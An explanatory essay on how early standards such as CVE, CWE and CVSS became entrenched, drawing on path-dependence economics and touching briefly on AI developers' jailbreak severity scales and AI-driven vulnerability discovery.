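# How early movers set the vocabulary and severity scales of AI cyber risk

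## What severity scales are and how early ones become hard to replace

A severity scale is an ordered set of labels or numbers for how bad a flaw, an event or a capability is. Computer security has several, and "Critical" is the highest level on at least three of them. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and labels scores of 9.0 or more Critical. In 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, published a draft scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI model that get past its safeguards, and Critical is the highest of its five grades. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rates a whole AI model as Critical when its ability to help with or carry out cyberattacks reaches the higher of the company's two defined levels.

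There is no way to convert one of these ratings into another. Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging program that became public in December 2021, scored the full 10 on CVSS. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find Log4Shell receives the lowest grade, because ordinary scanners already detect the flaw. Both ratings make sense, because CVSS measures how bad the flaw is, while the jailbreak scale measures what an attacker gains from the model. The vocabularies do mix, though. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise a jailbreak's grade if it turns up a new and hard-to-find "critical vulnerability in widely deployed software", where "critical" presumably has its older meaning.

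AI companies and governments have begun to tie decisions about safeguards to such labels, so it matters where the labels came from and how easy they are to change.

### Flaws, attacks and thresholds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is code or a procedure that successfully uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it.

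Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate tasks, and AI developers treat them differently. Anthropic aims to block automated exploit writing with the filters on its model Claude Fable 5. The filters allow more searching for vulnerabilities, because Anthropic argues that a reported flaw helps the people who must repair it more than the people who would abuse it. But the company also aims to block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find.

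That exception depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. Uplift shrinks as those tools improve. The imaginary Log4Shell jailbreak would have been rated more severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, even though the model does the same thing in both years.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer says stronger safeguards become necessary. Developers publish their thresholds, and what follows when a model reaches one, in policies called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic has said it uses its thresholds to decide when to upgrade its protections.

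Lists, catalogues, scores and thresholds serve different purposes, though people in the field often mention them together. A list of names gives each vulnerability an identifier, so people can be sure they mean the same one. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228 on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. A catalogue of types, such as the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), groups flaws by the mistake that caused them. A severity score ranks flaws by how serious they are, and a threshold sets the action to take at a given level.

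These tools involve very different amounts of judgment. Log4Shell's identifying number could have been different without any consequence, but a severity score depends on how much someone decided each property of a flaw should count. A score also becomes a threshold once a rule refers to it. A company that orders its staff to fix every flaw scored above 7 within thirty days has made 7 important, whether or not the formula's designers gave that score any special meaning.

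### The QWERTY keyboard

Economists use the ideas of path dependence and lock-in to explain why an early standard might last. Path dependence is the influence of early and partly accidental choices on which options remain practical later. Lock-in is a state in which a standard persists because switching takes money and effort, whether or not a better one exists. Much of the discussion goes back to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), which is about why the top row of letters on a keyboard begins with QWERTY.

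Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars tended to jam when the typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams and arrived at something close to QWERTY. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics made the last adjustments. One adjustment moved the R to the top row, which let a salesman peck out TYPE WRITER without leaving that row.

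The machine sold poorly. By David's estimate, the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs avoided jamming in other ways, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row, DHIATENSOR, contains the letters needed to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

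Touch typing had arrived in the meantime. It came late in the 1880s, and from the beginning its teachers built it around Remington's layout. David picks out three features of the trade that then held QWERTY in place:

- Technical interrelatedness. A keyboard was worth little to an employer without typists who knew it, and the skill was worth little without machines to use it on.
- Economies of scale. Every QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase, and every machine made the layout a better one to learn.
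- Near-irreversible investment. A manufacturer could rearrange keys cheaply, but a typist could not cheaply relearn them, so the manufacturers gave way.

David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

Railway track gauges are a parallel case. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always used the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, and operators are reluctant to convert an existing line unless neighboring lines convert too.

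### Six adopters and two standards

The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the idea mathematically, first in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), and then in the article that made it well known, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). The central assumption is increasing returns, meaning that each adoption makes a standard more valuable to the next adopter. Two types of adopter arrive in random order, and each chooses whichever standard offers more benefit at that moment.

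In an invented example of the model, type R adopters prefer standard A and type S adopters prefer standard B. Each adopter values their preferred standard at 10 and the other at 5, and each standard gains 2 in value for every earlier adopter it has.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 2 × (adopters of A) | 5 + 2 × (adopters of B) |
| Type S | 5 + 2 × (adopters of A) | 10 + 2 × (adopters of B) |

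Suppose three Rs arrive, followed by three Ss. The Rs all take A. The first S gets 5 + 6 = 11 from A and 10 from B, so she takes A against her own preference. The next two Ss get 13 and 15 from A, so all six adopters end up with A. If the same people arrive in the opposite order, they all end up with B.

In this example, a lead of three is enough for lock-in. With a lead of two, an S would still compare 9 with 10 and choose B. If each arrival is equally likely to be an R or an S, the lead rises and falls at random until one side is three ahead. That takes nine arrivals on average, with a one in four chance that it happens in the first three.

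The payment needed to undo the result rises as A's lead grows. When A leads by three, an S is only 1 better off with A, so a payment of 2 would win her back to B. When A leads by fifty-three, she is 101 better off with A. Arthur calls this inflexibility, and finds that markets with increasing returns tend to have three other properties: nobody can predict the winner from preferences alone, small early events do not average out over time, and the winner may be the worse standard.

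The invented numbers cannot show that last property because they make A and B equally good. An example from Arthur's 1989 article can. Liebowitz and Margolis retell it in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. The first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B's value rises faster and would overtake A's if enough people adopted it. Each newcomer compares the current values and chooses A, so B is never adopted.

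Two of Arthur's side remarks fit severity scales better than his main model does. With standards, unlike machines, the payoff usually depends on who joins later as well as who has already joined, so Arthur expects that a belief that one standard will win can be enough to make it win. He also thinks lock-in most often begins with a good decision. People adopt a technology because it suits current conditions, and by the time those conditions change, the users and their equipment have adapted to it, so lock-in can happen without carelessness or bad luck. His examples include the 1950s programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways.

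### Whether persistence shows a mistake

In the best-known attack on the theory, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the keyboard evidence. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) reports "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to its main challenger, the layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932.

David had relied on wartime experiments by the US Navy, in which the gain from Dvorak's layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an account friendly to the layout, reports that fourteen typists in a 1944 study needed an average of 52 hours to match their old speed and finished 74 percent faster than they had been on QWERTY. But these were Dvorak's findings about his own invention, and a 1956 test by the US General Services Administration failed to confirm them, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.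 Three ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found an advantage of between 2.3 and 6.2 percent, which may well be too little to justify retraining. David's account of how QWERTY spread still holds up fairly well, but his claim that it was the wrong system has little support left.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) distinguish three situations in which an early choice lasts. In the first, the choice does no harm. In the second, it turns out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not an error. In the third, people knew of something better and had a feasible way to get it, even after counting the costs of switching. They call this "third-degree" path dependence and hold that only this kind shows a market failure. They think it is rare, and complain that writers make it seem plausible by drawing on the plausibility of the other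 two kinds. Margolis and Liebowitz (1997) write in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, "That something could happen doesn't mean that it does happen."

Liebowitz and Margolis base their argument for its rarity on Arthur's own example. If adopters know how the values will develop and expect many others to adopt, they will choose B at once. If they do not know, an owner of B has a reason to pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with a hundred adopters, a sole owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, against 1,450 for a sole owner of A. Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, adds that small groups can bargain their way to the better choice, and that firms build converters between rival standards when that is profitable. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejects the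 three-part scheme as of limited use for studying history and misleading for policy.

The skeptics seem right about the burden of proof for severity scales. Anyone who says an old scale is a mistake has to point to a better one that was available and would have been worth the effort and expense of adopting. Their remedies apply less well to these scales. Security scales are mostly free to use, so nobody can pay people to switch to a better one and expect to earn the money back. Spulber's small-group bargaining is more promising in AI than in software security generally, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, while a great many organizations use CVSS scores.

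### How a classification drops out of sight

A severity scale is harder to inspect than a keyboard, whose layout anyone can see. Hardly anyone who reads the word "Critical" beside a software flaw can see the decisions that produced that rating.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star observe that the standards and classifications people live among are "ordinarily invisible". Their cases, according to the Social Science Research Council, include the International Classification of Diseases and the sorting of people by race in South Africa under apartheid. Every category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They regard this as unavoidable, but also as an ethical choice that somebody has made.

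A severity scale might become hard to replace in stages. A committee debates how much weight to give each property of a flaw and settles on a formula. A database stores the result as a single number. Software sorts by that number and colors the top band red, and then a contract or regulation sets a deadline for everything in red. The technician working to that deadline has no reason to look at the weights. Anyone who wants to change them now has to deal with the database, the software and the contract, and years of old records will no longer be comparable with new ones. This example has all three of David's features: parts that only work together, a value that grows with use, and an investment that is hard to reverse. Most users have also forgotten that the weights were a choice, which makes them even harder to change.

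The economics and the sociology together suggest three questions about any severity scale. The first is who wrote it and for what work, since a formula that suits a software vendor may not suit a hospital that has to decide what to patch first. The second is why others adopted it. It may have been better than its rivals, or merely earlier, or free, or a government may have required it. The third is what happened when someone tried to change it. Such an attempt shows what the alternative was, what switching would have cost and who objected. Liebowitz and Margolis ask for this evidence before anyone calls a lasting standard a mistake.

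## CVE and CWE, the public lists of software flaws

CVE grew out of a record-keeping problem at MITRE, a nonprofit company that does technical work for the US government. In the late 1990s, MITRE protected its own network with scanners and intrusion detectors from many vendors, and its staff could not match one tool's findings with another's. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) attributes the problem to inconsistent names for the same flaw. For example, a flaw from 1991 let intruders into files shared over NFS, a network file system, by guessing an identifier. One vendor's database listed it as "nfs-guess", and another vendor's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check". The emergency response group CERT included it with other flaws in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Staff had to read all three descriptions to see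 that they overlapped.

There was also no consistent count of flaws. For NFS problems, the scanner had 13 tests, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) describes a web server flaw that reportedly had ten names across vendors' databases.

### A list with only names and descriptions

Mann and Christey wanted a public list with a unique name and a short description for each flaw, which was much simpler than the elaborate classifications other researchers were working on. They argued that every additional field in an entry would give people something else to disagree about, and doubted that the security community could agree even on how to record the affected operating system. They pointed out that chemists had a list of elements more than eighty years before Mendeleev arranged them in a table.

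A shared list also reduced the number of translations to maintain. Connecting *n* databases directly takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 sets of translations, which is 45 for ten databases. If each database translates only to the shared list, ten are enough. Some precision is lost, because two entries that correspond only loosely to the same CVE entry may not correspond to each other.

Even a bare list needs a rule for what counts as one flaw. Mann and Christey took theirs from existing security tools and databases, which they thought had converged on a level of detail more specific than "buffer overflow" but more general than each individual fault in each program. The scanner makers of the 1990s therefore influenced what CVE would count as a separate flaw. Mann and Christey expected later revisions but thought agreeing on a first standard was more urgent.

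They also saw that names had commercial value. One of the most complete databases was under copyright, and its owner did not allow free distribution. They therefore thought a common list had to be "politically" sharable and might need a single neutral authority to settle conflicts. MITRE took that role. The first editorial board had members from 19 organizations, and the list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries.

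It was not obvious at first that CVE would succeed. In October 1999, Marcus Ranum, who ran the security company NFR, wrote that he probably would not rewrite his product's alerts to use CVE without huge demand, and that he expected other vendors to "wait and see" (quoted in Doty, 1999, *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*). In the same discussion, Royds (1999) complained that CVE's board had academics and developers but no users, such as system administrators and corporate security staff.

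By the time Shostack wrote *Happy Birthday, CVE!*, MITRE's compatibility program covered more than 230 products and services. This fits Arthur's model of increasing returns, because each tool that used the identifiers made them more useful to the owner of the next tool. But CVE was also free, public and independent of any one vendor, which gave it advantages over what existed, and it is hard to name a better list that the industry passed over in 1999.

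### Log4Shell from report to database

On November 24, 2021, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud reported the Log4Shell flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected logging program. Apache is also a CVE Numbering Authority, an organization permitted to assign CVE identifiers. Two days later, Apache reserved CVE-2021-44228 for the flaw, and it published the record on December 10.

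Apache's CVE record linked Log4Shell to three types of mistake in the CWE catalogue: improper input validation, uncontrolled resource consumption, and deserialization of untrusted data (rebuilding a program's internal objects from data that an outsider may have tampered with). The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, takes in every CVE record. Its analysts have traditionally added a severity score, a list of affected products and a weakness type, which NIST calls enrichment. For Log4Shell, they chose a fourth type, CWE-917, in which a program treats text from an outsider as an instruction.

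Apache and NIST used the same CVE identifier for a well-studied flaw but disagreed on its CWE classification. They listed four types between them, and no type appeared on both lists.

### How CWE sorts mistakes

CWE grew out of CVE. In 2005 Christey published a preliminary catalogue called PLOVER, which sorted about 1,500 real flaws with CVE identifiers into some 290 types. MITRE combined it with classifications from companies and academics and released the first CWE drafts in 2006. CWE therefore started largely from flaws that people had already found and reported.

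Its main hierarchy has four levels. Log4Shell's NVD type sits in it as follows:

- Pillar, the most abstract level: improper neutralization, meaning a failure to make incoming or outgoing data safe (CWE-707).
- Class: injection (CWE-74), and beneath it command injection (CWE-77).
- Base: expression language injection (CWE-917). A base is specific enough to suggest how to detect or prevent the mistake.
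- Variant: a still narrower type, usually tied to one language or technology. Log4Shell's classification stops above this level.

MITRE also publishes an annual Top 25 of the most dangerous weaknesses. The first, in 2009, relied on expert judgment. Since 2019 a formula has set the order, using recent CVE records and their CVSS severity scores:

Frequency = (records of this type − fewest records of any type) ÷ (most records of any type − fewest)

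Severity = (average CVSS score of this type − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest)

Danger score = frequency × severity × 100

Here is an invented example with three types, where individual CVSS scores run from 2 to 10.

| Type | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Danger score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,001 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Y | 201 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.875 | 17.5 |
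| Z | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

X ranks first because it is common, although its flaws are the mildest. Z scores zero because the formula always gives the rarest type a frequency of zero. If researchers then use a new tool to look for Y and report 400 more cases, Y's score rises to 52.5 and it overtakes X, even though no program has become less safe. The ranking therefore depends on what people have looked for and recorded, as well as on what programmers get wrong.

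### Who assigns the identifiers

NIST describes the numbering authorities as an international group of vendors and researchers. A vendor in the group normally decides first whether a flaw in its own product gets an identifier, though the person who reported the flaw can appeal. There is good reason for this, since the vendor knows the code and has to write the fix, but the vendor may also prefer to have fewer of its flaws publicly listed.

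Two open-source projects show that software makers can have different incentives when assigning CVE identifiers. In 2023 an old bug in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received an identifier, and the NVD rated the bug 9.8 out of 10. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, objected that it was not a security flaw, and the NVD later cut the score to 3.3. Curl became a numbering authority in January 2024, which gave it more control over such claims. The Linux kernel's developers did the same a month later, but they assign an identifier to almost any bug fix, on the grounds that almost any kernel bug might have security consequences. A count of CVE records by product therefore partly reflects each maker's policy on assigning identifiers.

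The details of listed flaws can be unreliable too. *Towards the Detection of Inconsistencies in Public Security Vulnerability Reports* (Dong et al., 2019) compared the affected software versions in two decades of reports with those in the NVD, and only about 60 percent matched exactly. It is much harder to count the flaws that vendors fix without requesting an identifier, since a silent fix may leave no public trace.

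Royds's complaint about the board still has some force. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August 5 list 24 members. Three work for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that pays for the program, and at least eight work for technology companies, including Microsoft, Broadcom and Red Hat. None is listed with a hospital, bank or power company. But users now have the CVE Consumer Working Group, whose *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework* is based on the tasks people perform with CVE records and how missing or wrong information would interfere with each one.

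At the same August meeting, the Board again discussed what counts as one flaw. A numbering authority had begun to group several vulnerabilities into a single record, citing rising volumes and efficiency. Participants worried that this would disrupt tools that expect one record per flaw, and generally agreed the program should reinforce the existing rule. By 2026, so much software relied on that rule that changing it would have been disruptive.

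### The contract scare of April 2025

The US government has always been CVE's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*. In a letter that became public on April 15, 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned the CVE Board that MITRE's contract to run CVE and related programs would expire on April 16, Government Technology reported. MITRE told the Board that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, tool vendors, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure", as quoted by MeriTalk.

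CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Hartman, then a senior CISA official, later said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem of contract administration. That may be true, but anyone who depends on CVE still has reason to worry, because paperwork at one agency brought the program within hours of losing its operator.

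The episode showed how few people had a replacement ready, but because service never stopped, there is no way to tell from it how quickly an outage would have hurt anyone.

CVE Board members announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the program, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025). A month later, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened the European Union Vulnerability Database. A 2022 EU directive had required the database before the CVE funding scare, but the timing made it look like a backup for CVE.

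The European database still relies on CVE identifiers, the Institute for Security and Technology notes. It gives Europe its own place to publish and annotate records, but if new CVE identifiers stopped appearing, it would need another way to decide which reports concern the same flaw. The institute proposes a global catalogue with more inclusive governance and funding from several countries. Countries would then share control of the common list without anyone having to abandon it, which seems more realistic than creating a wholly separate one.

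CISA wants to keep its leading role, arguing that private organizations face conflicts of interest and may put "shareholder value over national security". This objection is fair for a company but weaker for a nonprofit such as the CVE Foundation, which has no shareholders. A commentator on Energy Central puts the contract at $40 million and believes the foundation has more than enough money lined up to take it over.

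### The NVD backlog

The NVD is a better test of dependence than the contract scare because it actually fell behind. A large backlog of unenriched records began to build up in early 2024. Pete Allor of Red Hat, who also sits on the CVE Board, told CyberScoop's *Infosec pros* that before it lost funding, the NVD had only 11 analysts for 20,000 to 40,000 flaws a year. That is between seven and fifteen flaws per analyst every working day. CISA responded with its own enrichment project, called "vulnrichment".

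NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but more than 48,000 new ones appeared. On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop enriching every record. AlgeriaTech's *What NIST actually changed* lists three groups that keep priority: flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that meets a federal definition of "critical". NIST still lists the rest, but as "Lowest Priority". It moved backlogged records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and users can ask by email for particular ones to be enriched.

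NIST also announced that it would no longer routinely give a flaw its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one. This change may matter more for severity ratings than the rest of the announcement, because the only score in the database for many flaws outside the priority groups may now come from the company that made the faulty product.

It is uncertain whether that makes the scores worse. Allor argues that NIST's analysts had limited knowledge of each product, so they assumed the worst case as a precaution. A vendor should know its own product better, but it also has a reason to choose a low score. The old practice at least let users see where two assessments disagreed.

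### Funding and volume in late 2026

CVE's immediate funding problem is over. At its January 2026 meeting, the CVE Board was told there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to an article on longform.social. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and reportedly moved CVE into a protected part of the budget, but even Board members could not see the terms, according to daily.dev's summary of reporting by CSO Online. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defense bill. DiMolfetta also reported that by August officials were warning Congress against rules that would limit the program's ability to adapt.

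The CVE list grew faster than forecast in 2026. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports more than 67,000 records for the year by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by November 13. It also gives a count of 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which recorded 48,150 for all of 2025.

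A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports about 1,300 high- and critical-severity records from notable organizations in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

It is harder to tell how much of this any one AI company has caused. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software, has helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Yet VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVE records up to November 9, about half a percent of the year's total. Some of the remaining flaws may not be fixed yet, and others may be listed without crediting Anthropic or may never receive an identifier. The public list is therefore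 a poor measure of how many flaws AI systems are finding.

The CVE Program is trying to bring in organizations that could report flaws on a large scale. Its Frontier AI Researcher pilot sets extra expectations for those that want to become numbering authorities. As of the August 19 meeting, the program had yet to settle concerns about duplicate findings, credit and which flaws these organizations should number.

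CISA responded in a September 2026 white paper, promising a "Quality Era" of better records. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly liked the aim but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that a large and growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected product. Without one, tools cannot reliably check whether a company runs the faulty software. Mann and Christey left the affected system out of their minimal list because nobody could agree on how to record it, and recording it is still a weak point 27 years later.

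The flood has also made severity labels matter more. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* shortened the time between reporting a flaw to the software's maker and disclosing it publicly. The limit had been 90 days and is now 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for all others, so a label can change a software team's deadline by 15 days.

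## How CVSS was designed and adopted

CVE gave each flaw a common name, but in 2003 the security industry still had no common way to rate a flaw's severity. Cisco, Symantec, the scanner maker Internet Security Systems and the emergency response center CERT/CC each had its own ratings, which measured different properties. That July, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), a group of company executives who advise the US president, commissioned a single system to replace them. NIAC's *The Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2004) introduced CVSS and set out the whole formula in about twenty pages.

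### Who wrote version 1

The heads of Cisco and Symantec chaired the NIAC working group, and a sixteen-person study group did the technical work. Five came from Cisco, three from Symantec, two each from eBay and CERT/CC, and one each from Microsoft, MITRE, Internet Security Systems and Qualys, another scanner maker. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) credits five people with writing the document: Mike Schiffman and Andrew Wright of Cisco, David Ahmad of Symantec, Gerhard Eschelbeck of Qualys, and Sasha Romanosky, then at eBay.

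Most of these organizations made software or equipment, sold security products or published information about flaws. The exception was eBay, which mainly had its own systems to defend. NIAC also had eleven reviewers, from organizations such as Stanford Hospital, the Union Pacific railroad and Mellon Financial, but none belonged to the study group.

The group divided the score into three stages. The base score covers properties of a flaw that are the same everywhere. The temporal score adjusts it for conditions that change, such as whether a working exploit or a fix exists. The environmental score then adjusts it for one organization, based on how many of its machines have the flaw and how much damage an attack could do there. NIAC regarded the environmental score as the final one and recommended that every federal agency calculate it.

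For the base score, version 1 multiplied 10 by four numbers, none of them above 1:

Base score = 10 × access × complexity × authentication × impact

Access was 1 if attackers could reach the flaw over a network and 0.7 if they could reach it only from the machine itself. Complexity fell to 0.8 if the attack needed special conditions, and authentication fell to 0.6 if the attacker had to log in. Impact was normally the average of three ratings, for loss of confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping the system running). Each rating was 0 for no loss, 0.7 for partial loss and 1 for complete loss.

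A remote flaw that gave an attacker complete control scored 10, while a local flaw that exposed every file on a machine but allowed no tampering or disruption scored 10 × 0.7 × ⅓ = 2.3.

NIAC did not explain where the weights came from, and its description did not always match the formula. It said the temporal stage could lower a score by at most 25 percent, but the smallest multipliers it listed (0.85, 0.87 and 0.90) together lower it by 33 percent.

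### Microsoft's four labels

In 2005 NIAC handed CVSS to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a nonprofit association of teams that handle security incidents for governments, companies and universities. Cisco stayed closely involved, and its employee Gavin Reid ran the project for FIRST. Cisco's *FIRST Urges Wide-Scale Adoption of New Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)* (2005) listed twelve organizations that had agreed to test the system, including IBM, Qualys and CERT/CC.

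Adoption was slow. *Ratings Game* (Naraine, 2006) reported that Microsoft, Oracle, Hewlett-Packard, Sun and Symantec had largely ignored CVSS in its first year, though they had helped introduce it. Microsoft kept its own four labels: critical, important, moderate and low. It said future changes would depend on what its customers wanted.

Microsoft could keep CVSS out of its bulletins, but it could not stop others from scoring its flaws. By February 2006, the NVD, a government database, had published CVSS scores for more than 15,000 vulnerabilities. Mike Caudill, who worked for Cisco and sat on FIRST's board, told Naraine that he already knew where to find a CVSS score for a Microsoft bulletin. While rival typewriter makers in David's history of the keyboard had to decide to offer QWERTY, CVSS could cover a software maker's products without any decision by the company, because the NVD scored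 the flaws and published the results for free.

A former head of research at the scanner maker Internet Security Systems recalls in SecurityWeek that adding CVSS scores to its products in 2005 "changed the industry". In 2007, the payment card industry added the scores to its security rules, which gave many merchants a reason to care about them.

### Repairs in version 2

FIRST's CVSS group began work on version 2 in April 2005, before most vendors had adopted version 1. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the original design had not gone through broad peer review. The group scored old flaws whose real effects were known, compared scores from different organizations and looked for the causes of disagreement. Mell and Scarfone (2007), in *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, also scored a large set of flaws and found version 1 useful but deficient in several ways.

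CVSS version 1 mixed up the difficulty of writing an exploit with the difficulty of using it. A flaw exploited by a major worm could score lower because the worm had been hard to write, even though that made no difference to its victims. Version 2 counted only how hard the attack was once an exploit existed. It also added a middle level of difficulty and a category for attacks from the same local network.

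Version 1 let the person scoring a flaw give extra weight to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The group moved this weighting to the environmental score because the right choice depends on whose data is at stake, and because analysts disagreed about it.

Analysts also disagreed about how to score cross-site scripting, a flaw in a website that lets an attacker run code in its visitors' browsers. Some scored the harm to the website and others the harm to visitors. For consistency, version 2 required analysts to score only the harm to the website, although the visitors may be the main victims.

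The new formula came partly from trial and error. The group set target scores for different combinations of losses, and James Yen, a statistician at NIST, looked for numbers that would reproduce them. He settled on 0.275 for a partial loss and 0.66 for a complete one, and said there was probably a way to optimize the fit numerically.

Other parts came from version 1. The group gave impact 60 percent of the weight and difficulty of attack 40 percent because that was roughly the balance it found in the old formula. It calculated this balance from the range of scores that impact and difficulty could each produce, using NIAC's unexplained multipliers and the group's own later change to one of them.

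The final equation left out two rules that the group had agreed on. Availability was supposed to count somewhat less than confidentiality and integrity, but all three were weighted equally. Whether an attacker needed local access was supposed to matter little, but in the last equation that Reid and colleagues record, needing local access lowers the difficulty part of the score by 60 percent, more than any other answer. They do not explain the reversal.

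Version 2 fixed some odd results. The score for the local flaw that exposed every file rose from 2.3 to 4.9. Scarfone and Mell (2009) applied both versions to about 11,000 flaws and found more varied scores under version 2. But *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later analysis found most flaws still scored in the medium range, which made it hard to decide what to fix first.

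### How a flaw scores 9.8

CVSS version 3.0 followed in 2015. Version 3.1, in 2019, clarified the instructions but kept the base equation. An analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, and seven of the answers have numeric values. The example here is a flaw that lets an attacker without an account take full control of a system over the internet, with no action by a user.

| Question | Answer | Number | Other possible answers |
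|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attack come from? | Any network | 0.85 | Local network 0.62, the machine itself 0.55, physical contact 0.2 |
| How complex is it? | Low | 0.77 | High 0.44 |
| What privileges does it need? | None | 0.85 | Low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| Does a user have to do something? | No | 0.85 | Yes 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 | Low 0.22, none 0 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 | Low 0.22, none 0 |
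| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 | Low 0.22, none 0 |

The remaining question, called Scope, is whether the damage crosses a security boundary into other components. In this example it does not. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.915
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87
3. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89
4. Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8

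The first step makes each further loss count for less. One high loss gives an impact of 3.6, two give 5.2 and three give 5.9. If Scope changes, CVSS uses a different equation, which includes a term raised to the fifteenth power, and the score in this example reaches the maximum of 10. Log4Shell had the same answers to the other seven questions and a changed Scope, so it scored 10.

Impact supplies 5.87 of the 9.76 points in version 3, or 60 percent, the same share as in version 2, which took it from version 1. This may be a coincidence, since mathematicians fitted the version 3 equation from scratch, but they fitted it to the judgments of experts who had worked with the older scores for years.

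Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical. Version 3 added the Critical label. The security company Flashpoint points out that the NVD used only Low, Medium and High for version 2. Small differences in the answers can change the label. If the flaw in the example needed a user to click on something, it would score 8.8 and drop from Critical to High.

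Changing the formula also changed how flaws' scores compared. Flashpoint describes a flaw that an attacker exploits by getting someone to open a malicious file in a program such as Adobe Reader. It scored 9.3 in version 2 and 7.8 in version 3. *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017) reports that Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of many web servers, went from 5.0 to 7.5. The gap between the two scores shrank from 4.3 points to 0.3, though neither flaw had become more or less dangerous.

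### An equation that nobody could explain

*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how the version 3 equation was made. Members of FIRST's group sorted a set of real flaws into five levels of severity. They then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each flaw in the right range of scores. There were five levels but only four ranges, so the mathematicians decided where the two middle levels belonged. They could not find an equation that fitted every case. The specification allows scores to be off by up to half a point, and it does not include the data needed to repeat the work.

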